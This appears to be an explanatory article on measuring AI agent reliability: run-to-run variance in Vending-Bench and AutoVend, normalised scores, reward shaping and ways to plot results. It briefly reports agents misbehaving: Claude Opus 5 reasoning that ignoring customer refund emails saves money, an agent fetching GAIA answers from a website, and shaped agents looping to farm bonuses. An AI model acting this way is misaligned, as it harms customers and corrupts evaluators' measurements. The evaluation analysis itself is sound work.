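When the score is money, one very profitable run can outweigh several failures in the average. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine filled. Its score was its final net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and published the lowest result along with the average.

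| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |

These models are old, but their results show how far an average can be from individual runs. Sonnet made a profit in three of its five runs. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,370. o3-mini made a profit in four of its five runs. An owner who wants the highest expected earnings would choose Sonnet, while one who mainly wants to avoid a loss might choose o3-mini. However, five runs are too few to be confident that o3-mini loses money less often.

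The human has the best worst-case score in the table, but it comes from a single run. Backlund and Petersson point out that each model had five runs, and so more chances to do badly. They expect a person's results to vary much less than the models' do. This is plausible, but a single run can't show how much a person's results vary.

An agent can also fail completely to run the business and still finish with a figure like Sonnet's $476, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

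According to Epoch AI's guide to the newer version, *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now lasts a full simulated year, and suppliers may cheat or deliver late. The headline score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs. The average alone doesn't show whether an agent performed steadily in all five runs or did well in four and collapsed in one.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on a larger business with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan of starting capital. Each model ran the business three times, for 180 simulated days each time. The simulated world used the same random seed in every run, so the results differed only because of the agents' decisions and their effect on demand.

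Shi and colleagues report the average and the standard deviation. With only three runs, these two numbers narrow down the lowest and highest results, because the three differences from the average must add up to zero and the standard deviation fixes the sum of their squares. The lowest run therefore lies between 0.58 and 1.15 standard deviations below the average, and the highest lies within the same range above it. The last two columns use these limits, assuming the usual sample formula for the standard deviation.

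| Final assets, thousand yuan | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 270–290 | 329–349 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 129–139 | 158–168 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 103–118 | 150–165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 90–96 | 110–116 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 43–67 | 116–140 |

Kimi K3 earned a little less than Sonnet 5.5 on average, but its worst run ended more than 22,000 yuan lower. Even that run made a profit, since all 15 runs in the study finished with more than the starting capital.

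GPT-6.1 Sol has the second-largest standard deviation, but that is no reason to avoid it, because its worst run beat every run by the other models. That run also beat a conventional stock-control program that Shi and colleagues used for comparison, which ended with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol's standard deviation is about 11% of its average, the same as Sonnet 5.5's, while Kimi K3's is 46%. Shi and colleagues conclude that consistency and economic success are distinct abilities. Three runs per model are enough to show that Kimi K3's results vary, but too few to show how bad a rare run might be.

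A money score also leaves out harm that costs the agent nothing, so customers might regard an agent's most profitable run as its worst. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

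### Choosing by the best score

Ranking the *AutoVend* models by their best run would almost certainly put Kimi K3 ahead of Sonnet 5.5, although Sonnet 5.5 earned more on average and had a much better worst run. The best of several scores depends on the spread as well as the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10 can therefore expect a best score of about 82, while one that averages 75 with a standard deviation of 2 can expect only about 77. The difference grows with more runs, because the best of 100 runs is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

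Researchers encountered this problem earlier with agents that learn to play video games. At the time, most papers chose among trained agents by their average score, but some chose by the highest. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination of game and algorithm. Each trained agent then played 100 games. This separated the variation between training seeds from the variation between games played by one agent. Many papers had mixed the two by taking a single score per seed.

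In Q*bert, agents trained with the a2c algorithm averaged 2,425 points, which was among their rarest scores. Each agent's scores formed two clusters, one below the average and one above it. The other two algorithms didn't produce this pattern in Q*bert, so the game was probably not the cause. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten agents, so the difference was between agents. A single average per game would have hidden both patterns.

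Clary and colleagues report an average Q*bert score of 2,425.4 ± 53.8, where the second number is the standard error. If it covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of the individual scores was about 1,700 points. A reader who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would expect nearly every game to end close to 2,425, but few did.

Choosing the agent with the highest average is safer than choosing the one with the highest single score, but it also favours erratic agents when the averages come from few runs. Suppose ten agents all have a true average of 70, five with a standard deviation of 2 and five with a standard deviation of 10, and a tester runs each agent five times. The steady agents' measured averages will typically be within a point of 70, while the erratic agents' will typically be off by four or five points. The highest average will usually belong to an erratic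 agent and will be about 75. When the tester runs that agent again, it will average about 70, and its developers may wrongly suspect that something has broken.

Clary and colleagues recommend running each trained agent many times, publishing all of its scores, and correcting for the bias from selecting the best-scoring agent. One correction they suggest is to collect new scores from the chosen agent. If the tester reports only the new scores, the result excludes the lucky runs that helped the agent win. Collecting them takes little compute compared with training more agents.

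The best score is the right measure when a user can easily run the agent several times, recognise the best result and discard the others. A designer who asks for ten logos and uses one benefits from an erratic agent. But a shop that uses an agent to run one vending business for a year gets a single run and has to accept the result.

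## Normalised scores above 1.0

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to average, because 400 points may be a poor result in one video game and a superb one in another. Researchers therefore rescale the scores first. For each task they choose a low and a high reference score and calculate

normalised score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

The low reference then counts as 0 and the high reference as 1. For Atari games, the low reference is usually the average score of a program that acts at random, and the high reference is that of a human tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists these as 1.7 and 30.5 points for the game Breakout. An agent that scores 16.1 points in Breakout has a normalised score of (16.1 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7) = 0.5, and one that scores 59.3 has 2.0.

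A normalised score of 1.0 means that the agent's result equals the reference, not that the agent is perfect or always succeeds. In Pong, random play averages −20.7 and the human tester 14.6, but the best possible result is 21, so a perfect player would have a normalised score of 1.18. An agent that scores 2.0 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest averages 1.0, although half of its episodes are no better than random play.

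Scores above 1.0 have two common causes. The agent may have done better than the reference, or its score may include bonuses for progress that the reference score leaves out.

### References that an agent can beat

A normalised score always lies between 0 and 1 if the references are the lowest and highest possible scores (*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, 2022). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses such a scale, on which 1 is roughly the best result known to be achievable.

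Even on such a scale, a middling average can come from very different behaviour. In one task used by Carr and colleagues, an agent gets 1,000 points for reaching the far corner of a grid, loses 1,000 if a patrolling robot catches it, and loses 1 point per step. They normalise the score by adding 1,000 and dividing by 2,000. Some agents learned to wait in a safe corner for all 100 steps, which loses 100 points and gives a normalised score of 0.45. An agent that reached the goal in 45% of episodes and was caught in the rest would average about the same.

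A human reference is easier to beat. *GDI* (2021) argues that the usual Atari reference is far below the best human players, so calling a score above it superhuman is misleading. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses human world records instead, but agents can beat those too. Some games can go on for ever, so the paper caps scores in those games at twice the record when it calculates a mean.

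A few very high scores can dominate a mean. If an agent scores 0.5 on each of nine games and 20 on a tenth, its mean is 2.45 and its median is 0.5. The 2019 paper describes the median as more relevant for this reason. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) also gives the share of games in which the agent's normalised score is above 1. How much each extra point adds to a normalised score depends on the distance between the game's reference scores. Ten extra points add 0.35 in Breakout but less than 0.001 in Q*bert, where the references are more than 13,000 points apart.

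A normalised average can be far above 1 even when some runs fail. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, although two of its five runs made no profit. If the $500 of starting capital counts as 0 and the human's $844 as 1, that average becomes 5.0. It would have been 3.4 if the human had finished with $1,000.

Some normalised scores set 1.0 at a threshold for success instead of at human performance. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) rescales results from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, so that random play is 0 and the benchmark's success threshold is 1. Any single episode above 1.0 is a success, but an average above 1.0 doesn't mean that most episodes succeeded. For example, ten episodes average 1.2 if four score 3.0 and six score 0.

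### An average of 0.90 with 90% or 60% success

Suppose the shop also tries two agents that claim compensation from suppliers for damaged stock. An experienced member of staff typically recovers $100 per claim, so $0 counts as 0 and $100 as 1. A claim succeeds if the agent recovers at least $100. Agent A recovers exactly $100 on nine claims out of ten and nothing on the tenth. Agent B recovers $140 on six claims out of ten and $15 on each of the other four. Their average scores are

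Agent A: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Agent B: 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.84 + 0.06 = 0.90

This example is hypothetical. The average score of 0.90 is also Agent A's success rate, but it is far from Agent B's. B's scores also vary more than is possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average.

One remedy is to cap the scores. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a common version that replaces scores above 1 with 1 and scores below 0 with 0. Capping each episode leaves Agent A at 0.90 and lowers Agent B to 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.66, which is much closer to its success rate.

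The cap also removes real differences. An Agent C that recovers $100 on six claims out of ten and $15 on the rest has the same capped average as B, 0.66, although B recovers $24 more per claim on average. Whether to cap depends on what the extra is worth. For supplier claims, the shop keeps every dollar above $100, so the uncapped average is the right measure of income. If the task were to pay customers what they are owed, an agent that paid out 140% would be making a mistake, and even a capped score would be too high.

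Whether the tester applies the cap before or after averaging also matters. Capping Agent B's average instead of its episode scores leaves it at 0.90, which is already below 1. Capping Sonnet's Vending-Bench average would reduce it from 5.0 to 1.0, which would still hide the unprofitable runs.

### Bonuses for progress

An agent that learns by trial and error may fail thousands of times before it first earns a reward for success. Reward shaping gives it smaller rewards along the way. In the best-understood version, the designer assigns each state of the task a number, called its potential, that indicates how close the agent is to finishing. After each step, the agent receives a bonus equal to the potential of the new state minus that of the previous one.

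Suppose a refund task has a potential of −0.2 at the start, −0.15 once the agent has found the order, −0.05 once it has checked the policy, and 0 when the case closes. The bonuses are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. If the agent loses its place after checking the policy and falls back to −0.15, it gets a penalty of 0.10, then a bonus of 0.10 when it checks the policy again. The total is always the end potential minus the start potential, here 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, because the sum telescopes, meaning that every potential in between is added once and subtracted once.

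A failed episode also ends with the case closed, at a potential of 0, so it collects the same 0.2. If success is worth 1, a successful episode scores 1.2 and a failed one 0.2. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time averages

0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.90

This is true of both the fixed-failure agent and the random-failure agent. Neither has beaten any reference, because an agent that always succeeded would score 1.2. The mistake is to compare a score that includes the bonus with references of 0 and 1, which exclude it. If the references include the bonus, constant failure scores 0.2 and constant success scores 1.2, so the normalised score is (0.90 − 0.2)/(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.70.

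Learning methods usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to adjust the bonus for this. If Φ is the potential, a step from state s to state s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus provably doesn't change which policy (way of choosing actions) is best. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is because the discounted bonuses from a given start add the same constant to every policy's total. Unless the designer knows more about the task, no other kind of bonus for moving between states guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

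The guarantee requires every episode to end at the same potential, normally 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that other end potentials can change which policy is best. For example, suppose a refund case that ends with only an apology kept a potential of 0.6. The agent would earn 0.8 by apologising and an average of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 by attempting the refund with a 50% chance of success, so it would learn to apologise. The 2023 paper still allows non-zero end potentials in its own method because they can speed up learning.

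### Starts at different distances

The bonus depends on the starting point but not on the policy. Suppose the 70 tasks that the fixed-failure agent solves start at −0.2, while the 30 gift-card tasks it fails need more steps and start at −1. The agent scores 1.2 on each task it solves and 1.0 on each task it fails. Its average is 1.14, and every episode scores at least 1.0, although 30% of them are failures.

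The random-failure agent also averages 1.14 on these tasks, but its scores range from 0.2 to 2.0. The different starts add about 0.13 to its variance, all of it between tasks. This raises its intraclass correlation from 0 to 0.39, which makes some tasks look harder for it than others, although its chance of success is 70% on all of them.

Designers can avoid this by dividing each potential by its size at the start, so that every episode begins at −1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) do this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, in experiments where agents cross a small grid and see only nearby squares. The agent has 324 steps to find an opening in a wall and reach the goal. Reaching the goal earns at most 1, and less if the agent is slow.

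The results include totals well above 1, and some of the highest come from failed episodes. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, an agent that stands still receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 at every step. Discounting keeps these small rewards from changing the best policy, but they add up in an undiscounted total. In one set-up, three of ten training runs never learned the task. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time totalled between 2.51 and 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for the few that reached the goal.

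Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the reward for standing still could explain the failed runs. They shifted the potential so that the agent received a small penalty for standing still, and two of ten runs still never learned. They leave the cause open. The totals come from training, and the published success rates are unaffected because the final tests used only the task reward.

Shaping can also make an agent fail more often while it is learning. In another task, a strip of lava replaces the wall. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and brings the potential to 0, so the agent receives the rest of its bonus at once. Halfway along the route, this bonus is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same discounted total either way, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training hasn't learned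 this. With a potential based on straight-line distance and the wider field of view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

A simpler design rewards progress but does not penalise moving back, so an agent can earn unlimited bonuses by going round in a loop. In the best-known case, which Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998, an agent on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles and collect reward on each lap. At the refund desk, an agent that earned 0.05 for each order look-up could reach 0.90 by looking up the same order 18 times, without issuing a refund.

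Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two designs, using straight-line distance to the goal to measure progress in both. The potential-based design deducted reward when the agent moved away, and the other didn't. Without the deduction, no agent learned its task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, these agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, compared with between 2.05 and 2.50 under the potential-based design. Such a score has no useful upper reference because it depends mainly on how long the agent is allowed to continue.

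Designers can also limit how often an agent collects each bonus. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". The agent gets a bonus for completing a simpler instruction that helps, such as going to the red ball, but only once per episode, so it can't collect the same bonus repeatedly as the bicycle agent did.

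The limit alone wouldn't keep scores at or below 1.0, because a successful refund with four bonuses of 0.05 would still score 1.2. ELLA therefore subtracts the bonuses at the end of each successful episode, so that a success earns the same reward as it would without shaping. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, because subtracting them would remove the reward for partial progress and might slow learning again.

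Mirchandani and colleagues derive an upper limit on each bonus so that an agent can't earn more by failing than by succeeding. Ignoring discounting, four bonuses must total less than the reward for the slowest success, so each must be below 0.25 if that reward is 1. With bonuses of 0.05, a refund agent that succeeds 70% of the time and collects all four bonuses whenever it fails would average 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is above its success rate, but no episode scores more than 1.0.

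### Shaped training and unshaped tests

The simplest way to keep bonuses out of a published score is to use them only in training, as *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. In its test, a newcomer joins a simulated community with a hidden rule, for example that everyone must leave by the left-hand door. The newcomer has two goals of its own, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving, and must infer the rule from other people's behaviour and the penalties for violations.

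Some of their agents learned from scratch by trial and error. These agents got 10 points for each goal and lost points for each step, collision and broken rule. In a shaped version of this reward, they also got 6 points for each move toward the current goal and lost 6 for each move away from it. Twenty moves toward a goal were worth 120 points, six times as much as reaching both goals. A score based on this shaped reward would mostly have measured how far the agents had to walk.

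The final tests did not count the points. Task success is the share of the two goals that the agent reached, and joint success requires reaching both goals without breaking a rule.

| Tests in the familiar layout | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| First network design, without shaping | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| First network design, with shaping | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| Second network design, without shaping | 16.0% | 12.7% |
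| Second network design, with shaping | 54.7% | 7.3% |

With shaping, the agents learned to reach their goals more often, but not to do so within the rules. Joint success appeared to fall for the second design, but this is weak evidence of harm because the difference was 19 successes against 11 in 150 episodes, and each rule had only one training run per condition. The comparison is at least fair, since all the agents took the same unshaped test.

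Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on related exercises. In one, the model earned 1 for choosing the right rule from a list and 0.1 for answering in the required format, so a correct answer could score 1.1. A model that was right 70% of the time and always kept to the format would average 0.80. Li and colleagues report the share of correct answers rather than the average score. That share rose from 16.6% to 47.0% with training.

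Carr and colleagues likewise trained agents with shaped rewards and tested them on the original task. The agents improved faster at first with shaping, but some ended up worse than agents trained without it. This would have been harder to notice if the test scores had included the shaping bonuses.

### What to report

The claims agents and the refund agent with a shaping bonus all average 0.90, but capping the scores doesn't make that average a success rate for every agent.

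| | Claims agent A | Claims agent B | Refund agent with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Score when it succeeds | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Score when it fails | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average with each episode capped at 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The refund agent's capped average is still too high because its failures keep their bonus of 0.2. Testers should therefore publish the success rate and the average score separately, preferably with separate average scores for successful and failed episodes. A single figure can leave out a lot. In *NormGym*, Claude Opus 5 had a task success of 95.7% in the familiar layout, but it reached both goals without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of episodes.

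Testers should also report the two references behind a normalised score in their original units, and explain where they came from and how many runs they are based on. Readers can then convert the score back to points or dollars, or replace a weak reference with a better one. If the score includes shaping bonuses, the references should include them too. A tester who caps the scores should give the limit, state whether it applies to episodes or to averages, and publish the uncapped figures too. For Agent B, the tester would report that 60% of claims succeeded and that the agent recovered $140 per successful claim and $15 per failed one. The tester would also state that 0 represents $0, that 1 represents the $100 a member of staff typically recovers, and that the average of 0.90 is uncapped.

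## Plotting a stability profile

A stability profile is the full pattern of an agent's results over tasks and repeats, and no single plot shows all of it. Some plots look different for the fixed-failure agent and the random-failure agent, while others are identical for both.

### A grid of tasks and runs

The most direct plot of pass-or-fail results is a grid with one column per task and one row per run. The grid below shows five runs on ten of the shop's tasks, with filled squares for successes and empty squares for failures.

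| | Fixed-failure agent | Random-failure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | ■ □ ■ ■ ■ □ ■ ■ ■ □ |
| Run 2 | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | ■ ■ ■ □ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ |
| Run 3 | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | □ ■ ■ ■ □ ■ □ ■ ■ □ |
| Run 4 | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | ■ ■ ■ □ ■ □ ■ □ ■ ■ |
| Run 5 | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | ■ □ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ ■ □ ■ |

The fixed-failure agent has solid columns, while the random-failure agent's failures are scattered. If each row is one day's pass through all the tasks, the grid can also show failures that cluster in time. The clustered-failure agent would have a mostly empty row on a day when the order database is slow.

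Chance can also produce a solid column. The random-failure agent solved the third task in all five runs, although its chance of success was 70% on every task. With 100 tasks, it would fill about 17 columns by chance. If the tester sorts the columns by number of successes, those 17 will sit side by side and look like a group of easy tasks.

A solid column also doesn't show why the runs agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, describes two faults that its team has since fixed. The agent failed every GAIA task that involved an Excel file, because its harness lacked a piece of software. In many other cases, it went straight to a website that had the GAIA answers. In a grid, the first fault leaves some columns empty and the second can fill others, and neither has much to do with the agent's ability.

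The dashboard reduces the grid to one coloured cell per task. The colour shows outcome consistency, which is 1 when all runs agree, so a task the agent always solves looks the same as one it never solves. For the 26 airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.795 consistency, and its *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports 20.5% and 0.761. These figures fit three runs per task (47 and 16 successes in 78 episodes each), although the paper describes five. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and Haiku on seven, so their displays would look nearly alike. But GPT-5.2 would have solved 12 or 13 tasks every time, and Haiku at most three. Colouring the cells by success rate would show this difference.

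Princeton's older table, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, includes two real agents with similar average success rates, 59.2% and 56.2%, but consistency scores of 0.65 and 0.35. The scores appear to come from the earlier formula, which gave the share of tasks where every run had the same result. If so, the first agent would have 17 solid columns out of 26 and the second would have nine. An agent with a similar average and the same chance of success on every task would have about two.

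### A histogram of success rates

A histogram shows how many tasks have each success rate. For 100 tasks with five runs each, the two agents' histograms would look roughly like this.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-failure agent | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Random-failure agent | 0 | 3 | 13 | 31 | 36 | 17 |

The fixed-failure agent's histogram has two spikes, while the random-failure agent's has one hump. The hump's width is due entirely to chance, because every task has the same success probability. With 50 runs per task, about nine tasks in ten would have an observed rate between 0.6 and 0.8. With one run per task, the random-failure agent's histogram would also have two spikes, with about 30 tasks at 0 and 70 at 1. Histograms of two agents are therefore comparable only if both agents had the same number of runs per task.

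A histogram can also mislead if it has more bars than there are possible success rates. Five runs allow only six different rates, so at least four bars in a ten-bar histogram will be empty however the agent performs.

### Pass@k and pass^k against k

Another plot shows pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (all successes) against the number of attempts, k. Both curves start at the average success rate. For the fixed-failure agent, they form one flat line at 0.70. For the random-failure agent, they spread apart quickly, to 0.91 and 0.49 at two attempts and 0.97 and 0.34 at three. The mixed agent's curves spread and then level off near 0.9, the share of tasks it can ever solve, and 0.5, the share it always solves.

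The gap between the curves is the probability that k runs of the same task give mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues also see the gap as a direct sign of how often agents fail at tasks they can solve.

If a developer publishes only the upper curve, the agent seems to get better with every attempt. Both curves are least certain at the right-hand end, because k there is close to the number of runs per task. Neither curve shows which tasks the agent fails.

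### Four plots for graded scores

In the earlier refund examples, Agent X pays either 60% or 100% of the refund with equal probability, and Agent Y pays 85% in 16 out of 17 episodes and nothing in the other. The table describes four common plots of scores for these agents and for the two 70% agents.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Either 70% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Equal bars at 0.6 and 1.0 | Tall bar at 0.85, short bar at 0 | Bars of 30% at 0 and 70% at 1 |
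| Box plot | Box from 0.6 to 1.0, line at 0.8 | Box flattened to a line at 0.85, dots at 0 | Box from 0 to 1, line at 1 |
| Violin plot | Two equal bulges | Large bulge around 0.85, small one around 0 | Small bulge around 0, large one around 1 |
| Share of episodes above each score | 100% up to 0.6, then 50% up to 1.0 | 94% up to 0.85, then none | 70% from 0 up to 1 |

The fixed-failure and random-failure agents share a column because all four plots pool the episodes from every task. Drawing a separate histogram, box or violin for each task would show the difference between them.

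The shape of a histogram of graded scores depends on the width of its bars. If one bar covers everything from 0.5 to 1.0, X's two results both fall in it and X looks perfectly steady.

In a box plot, the box spans the middle half of the scores and a line inside it marks the median. In the usual version, lines called whiskers extend from the box, and dots mark scores beyond them. Agent X's median line is at 0.8, halfway between its two results, although X never pays 80%. Agent Y's five failed payments all score zero, so they are plotted at the same spot and look like one. For pass-or-fail results the box is almost useless, because every agent with an average between 50% and 75% has the same box.

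The fourth plot shows the share of episodes that score above each threshold. For example, the curve's height at 0.5 is the share of episodes that score more than 0.5. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the average score. Agent X's curve is above the other agent's until 0.6, below it from 0.6 to 0.85, and above it again from 0.85 to 1.0, so neither agent is better at every threshold.

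This curve also works for normalised scores above 1.0. Claims agent B recovers 1.4 times the reference amount on 60% of claims and 0.15 times on the rest, so the curve's height at 1.0 is the agent's success rate, 60%. The area to the left of 1.0 is the capped average, 0.66, and the area to the right is the 0.24 that the cap removes.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, brought such curves into the testing of agents that learn by trial and error. They took the method and its name, performance profiles, from Dolan and Moré's work on comparing optimisation software. Each run is a separately trained agent, and the curve combines the runs from all tasks. On Atari games, the curves of two algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, cross at about twice the human score. IQN exceeds scores above that level more often, while Rainbow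 exceeds lower scores more often, a difference that ranking them by one average would hide.

Agarwal and colleagues also discuss a curve that shows the share of tasks whose average score is above each level. They advise against it because it is noisier and biased when there are few runs. But it separates the two refund agents better. With many runs per task, the random-failure agent's curve would stay at 100% until an average score of 0.7 and then drop to zero, because all its tasks have the same average. The fixed-failure agent's curve would stay at 70% up to 1. With only five runs per task, the random-failure agent's drop becomes a gradual slope, which is the bias Agarwal and colleagues warn about.

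### Why smoothing fails for pass-or-fail results

A violin plot replaces each score with a small bell curve centred on it, adds up the curves to get a smooth outline, and shows that outline with its mirror image. This smoothing is called kernel density estimation. It works well when scores can take any value in a range, but less well for pass-or-fail results, which can only be 0 or 1.

For either 70% agent, the violin has a large bulge centred on 1 for the successes and a smaller one centred on 0 for the failures. About half of the violin covers scores below 0 or above 1, and the rest covers scores in between, which are also impossible. Cutting the violin off at 0 and 1 removes only the part outside that range.

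The number of episodes also changes the violin's shape. Scott's rule, a common way of choosing the amount of smoothing, makes each bell curve narrower as the number of episodes grows. At a score of 0.5, the violin is more than a third of its maximum width with 7 successes in 10 episodes, but only about 3% with 70 in 100. A reader might conclude that the agent often half-succeeded in the smaller test and almost never did in the larger one, although it never half-succeeded in either.

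The documentation of the plotting library seaborn warns about curves that extend to impossible values and smooth curves drawn through a few repeated values. *KDE demo* adds that the finished plot may look normal despite these problems. Princeton's GPT-5.2 page shows the consistency scores of individual tasks as a smoothed curve. If each task had three runs, its score can only be 1 or 0.11, which plain bars would show more accurately.

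Smoothing can also distort graded scores. With 85 episodes, the same smoothing rule would turn Agent Y's single result of 0.85 into a bulge from about 0.7 to 1.0, wrongly suggesting that Y sometimes earns the full score.

### Spread and uncertainty

An error bar on an average often shows the standard error, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Agent X's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 regardless of the number of episodes, but the standard error of its average falls from 0.04 after 25 episodes to 0.01 after 400.

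*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends showing spread with a tolerance interval, which covers a chosen share of results, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence. The interval is wider when there are few runs, to allow for results the tester hasn't seen. With more runs, it settles on the true range for that share of results, whereas the width of a confidence interval for the average keeps shrinking towards zero.

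Standard deviation bars have a different weakness. For either 70% agent, the average plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 0.24 to 1.16. This range includes impossible scores above 1 and leaves out every failure, since a failure scores 0.

Some violin plots show belief about a success rate instead of the results of episodes. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) uses both kinds in one figure. The Toyota Research Institute team tested robots on tasks such as setting a breakfast table. The violins in the top row show how plausible each success rate is, given the observed successes and failures. In the bottom row, the violins for individual tasks show the actual scores, measured as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The team plots pass-or-fail results and graded scores differently because an average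 determines the whole distribution of a single pass-or-fail result, but not of a graded one.

To draw a belief violin, the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible. After s successes in n episodes, the belief follows a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. Any agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 episodes gets a violin that lies mostly between 0.39 and 0.89. With 70 successes in 100, it lies mostly between 0.60 and 0.78, and with 700 in 1,000, between 0.67 and 0.73. Someone who mistook the last violin for a plot of episode scores would think the agent scores about 0.7 every time, like the one that wrongly deducts a handling fee.

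*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two robot controllers to show how estimates of success rates narrow with more episodes. In its example, the first controller has 15 successes and 3 failures and the second has 11 and 6, so they could plausibly be equally good. With ten times as many episodes at the same rates, that is no longer plausible.

Belief violins can also look strange at the extremes. One of the Toyota robots never set the table in 50 attempts, yet its violin has an average of 1/52, or about 2%, because the calculation starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely. The TRI LBM Team explains this in a footnote.

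Pooling can make such a violin narrower than it should be. *WarmPrior* (2026) combines 600 episodes from three separately trained agents in each violin, and warns that this hides the differences between the agents. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools several tasks and notes that its violins do not show variation across tasks. If the shop ran the fixed-failure agent ten times on the same 100 tasks, its violin would be as narrow as for 1,000 different tasks, even though the repeats would add no information.

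### Percentiles across trained agents

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose two percentile-based tools for examining differences between separately trained agents, not between episodes of one trained agent. They trained each algorithm 100 times on each task with different random seeds, and scored each training run by its average over all its episodes.

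They show that standard deviations can hide failures here as well. When they trained the PPO algorithm to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, but the range within one standard deviation of the average excluded those runs. A standard test found significant departures from a bell curve in about two-thirds of their PPO and SAC results.

The paper's first tool, min-max IPR-90, is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. The lowest and highest observed scores replace those limits when they aren't known. For single refund episodes, min-max IPR-90 would be 40% for Agent X and 85% for Agent Y. Because of the 5% cut-off, Y's figure would fall from 85% to zero if its payment failed once in 21 episodes instead of once in 17. Both 70% agents would have an IPR-90 of 100%, as would any pass-or-fail agent with an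 average between 5% and 95%.

The second tool, run-wise percentile highlighting, plots each agent's score during training. It draws all the curves faintly and highlights the runs that rank at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The more common plot shows the average score at each moment with a shaded band around it. If some agents learn early and others never do, the average curve doesn't match any individual agent's curve.

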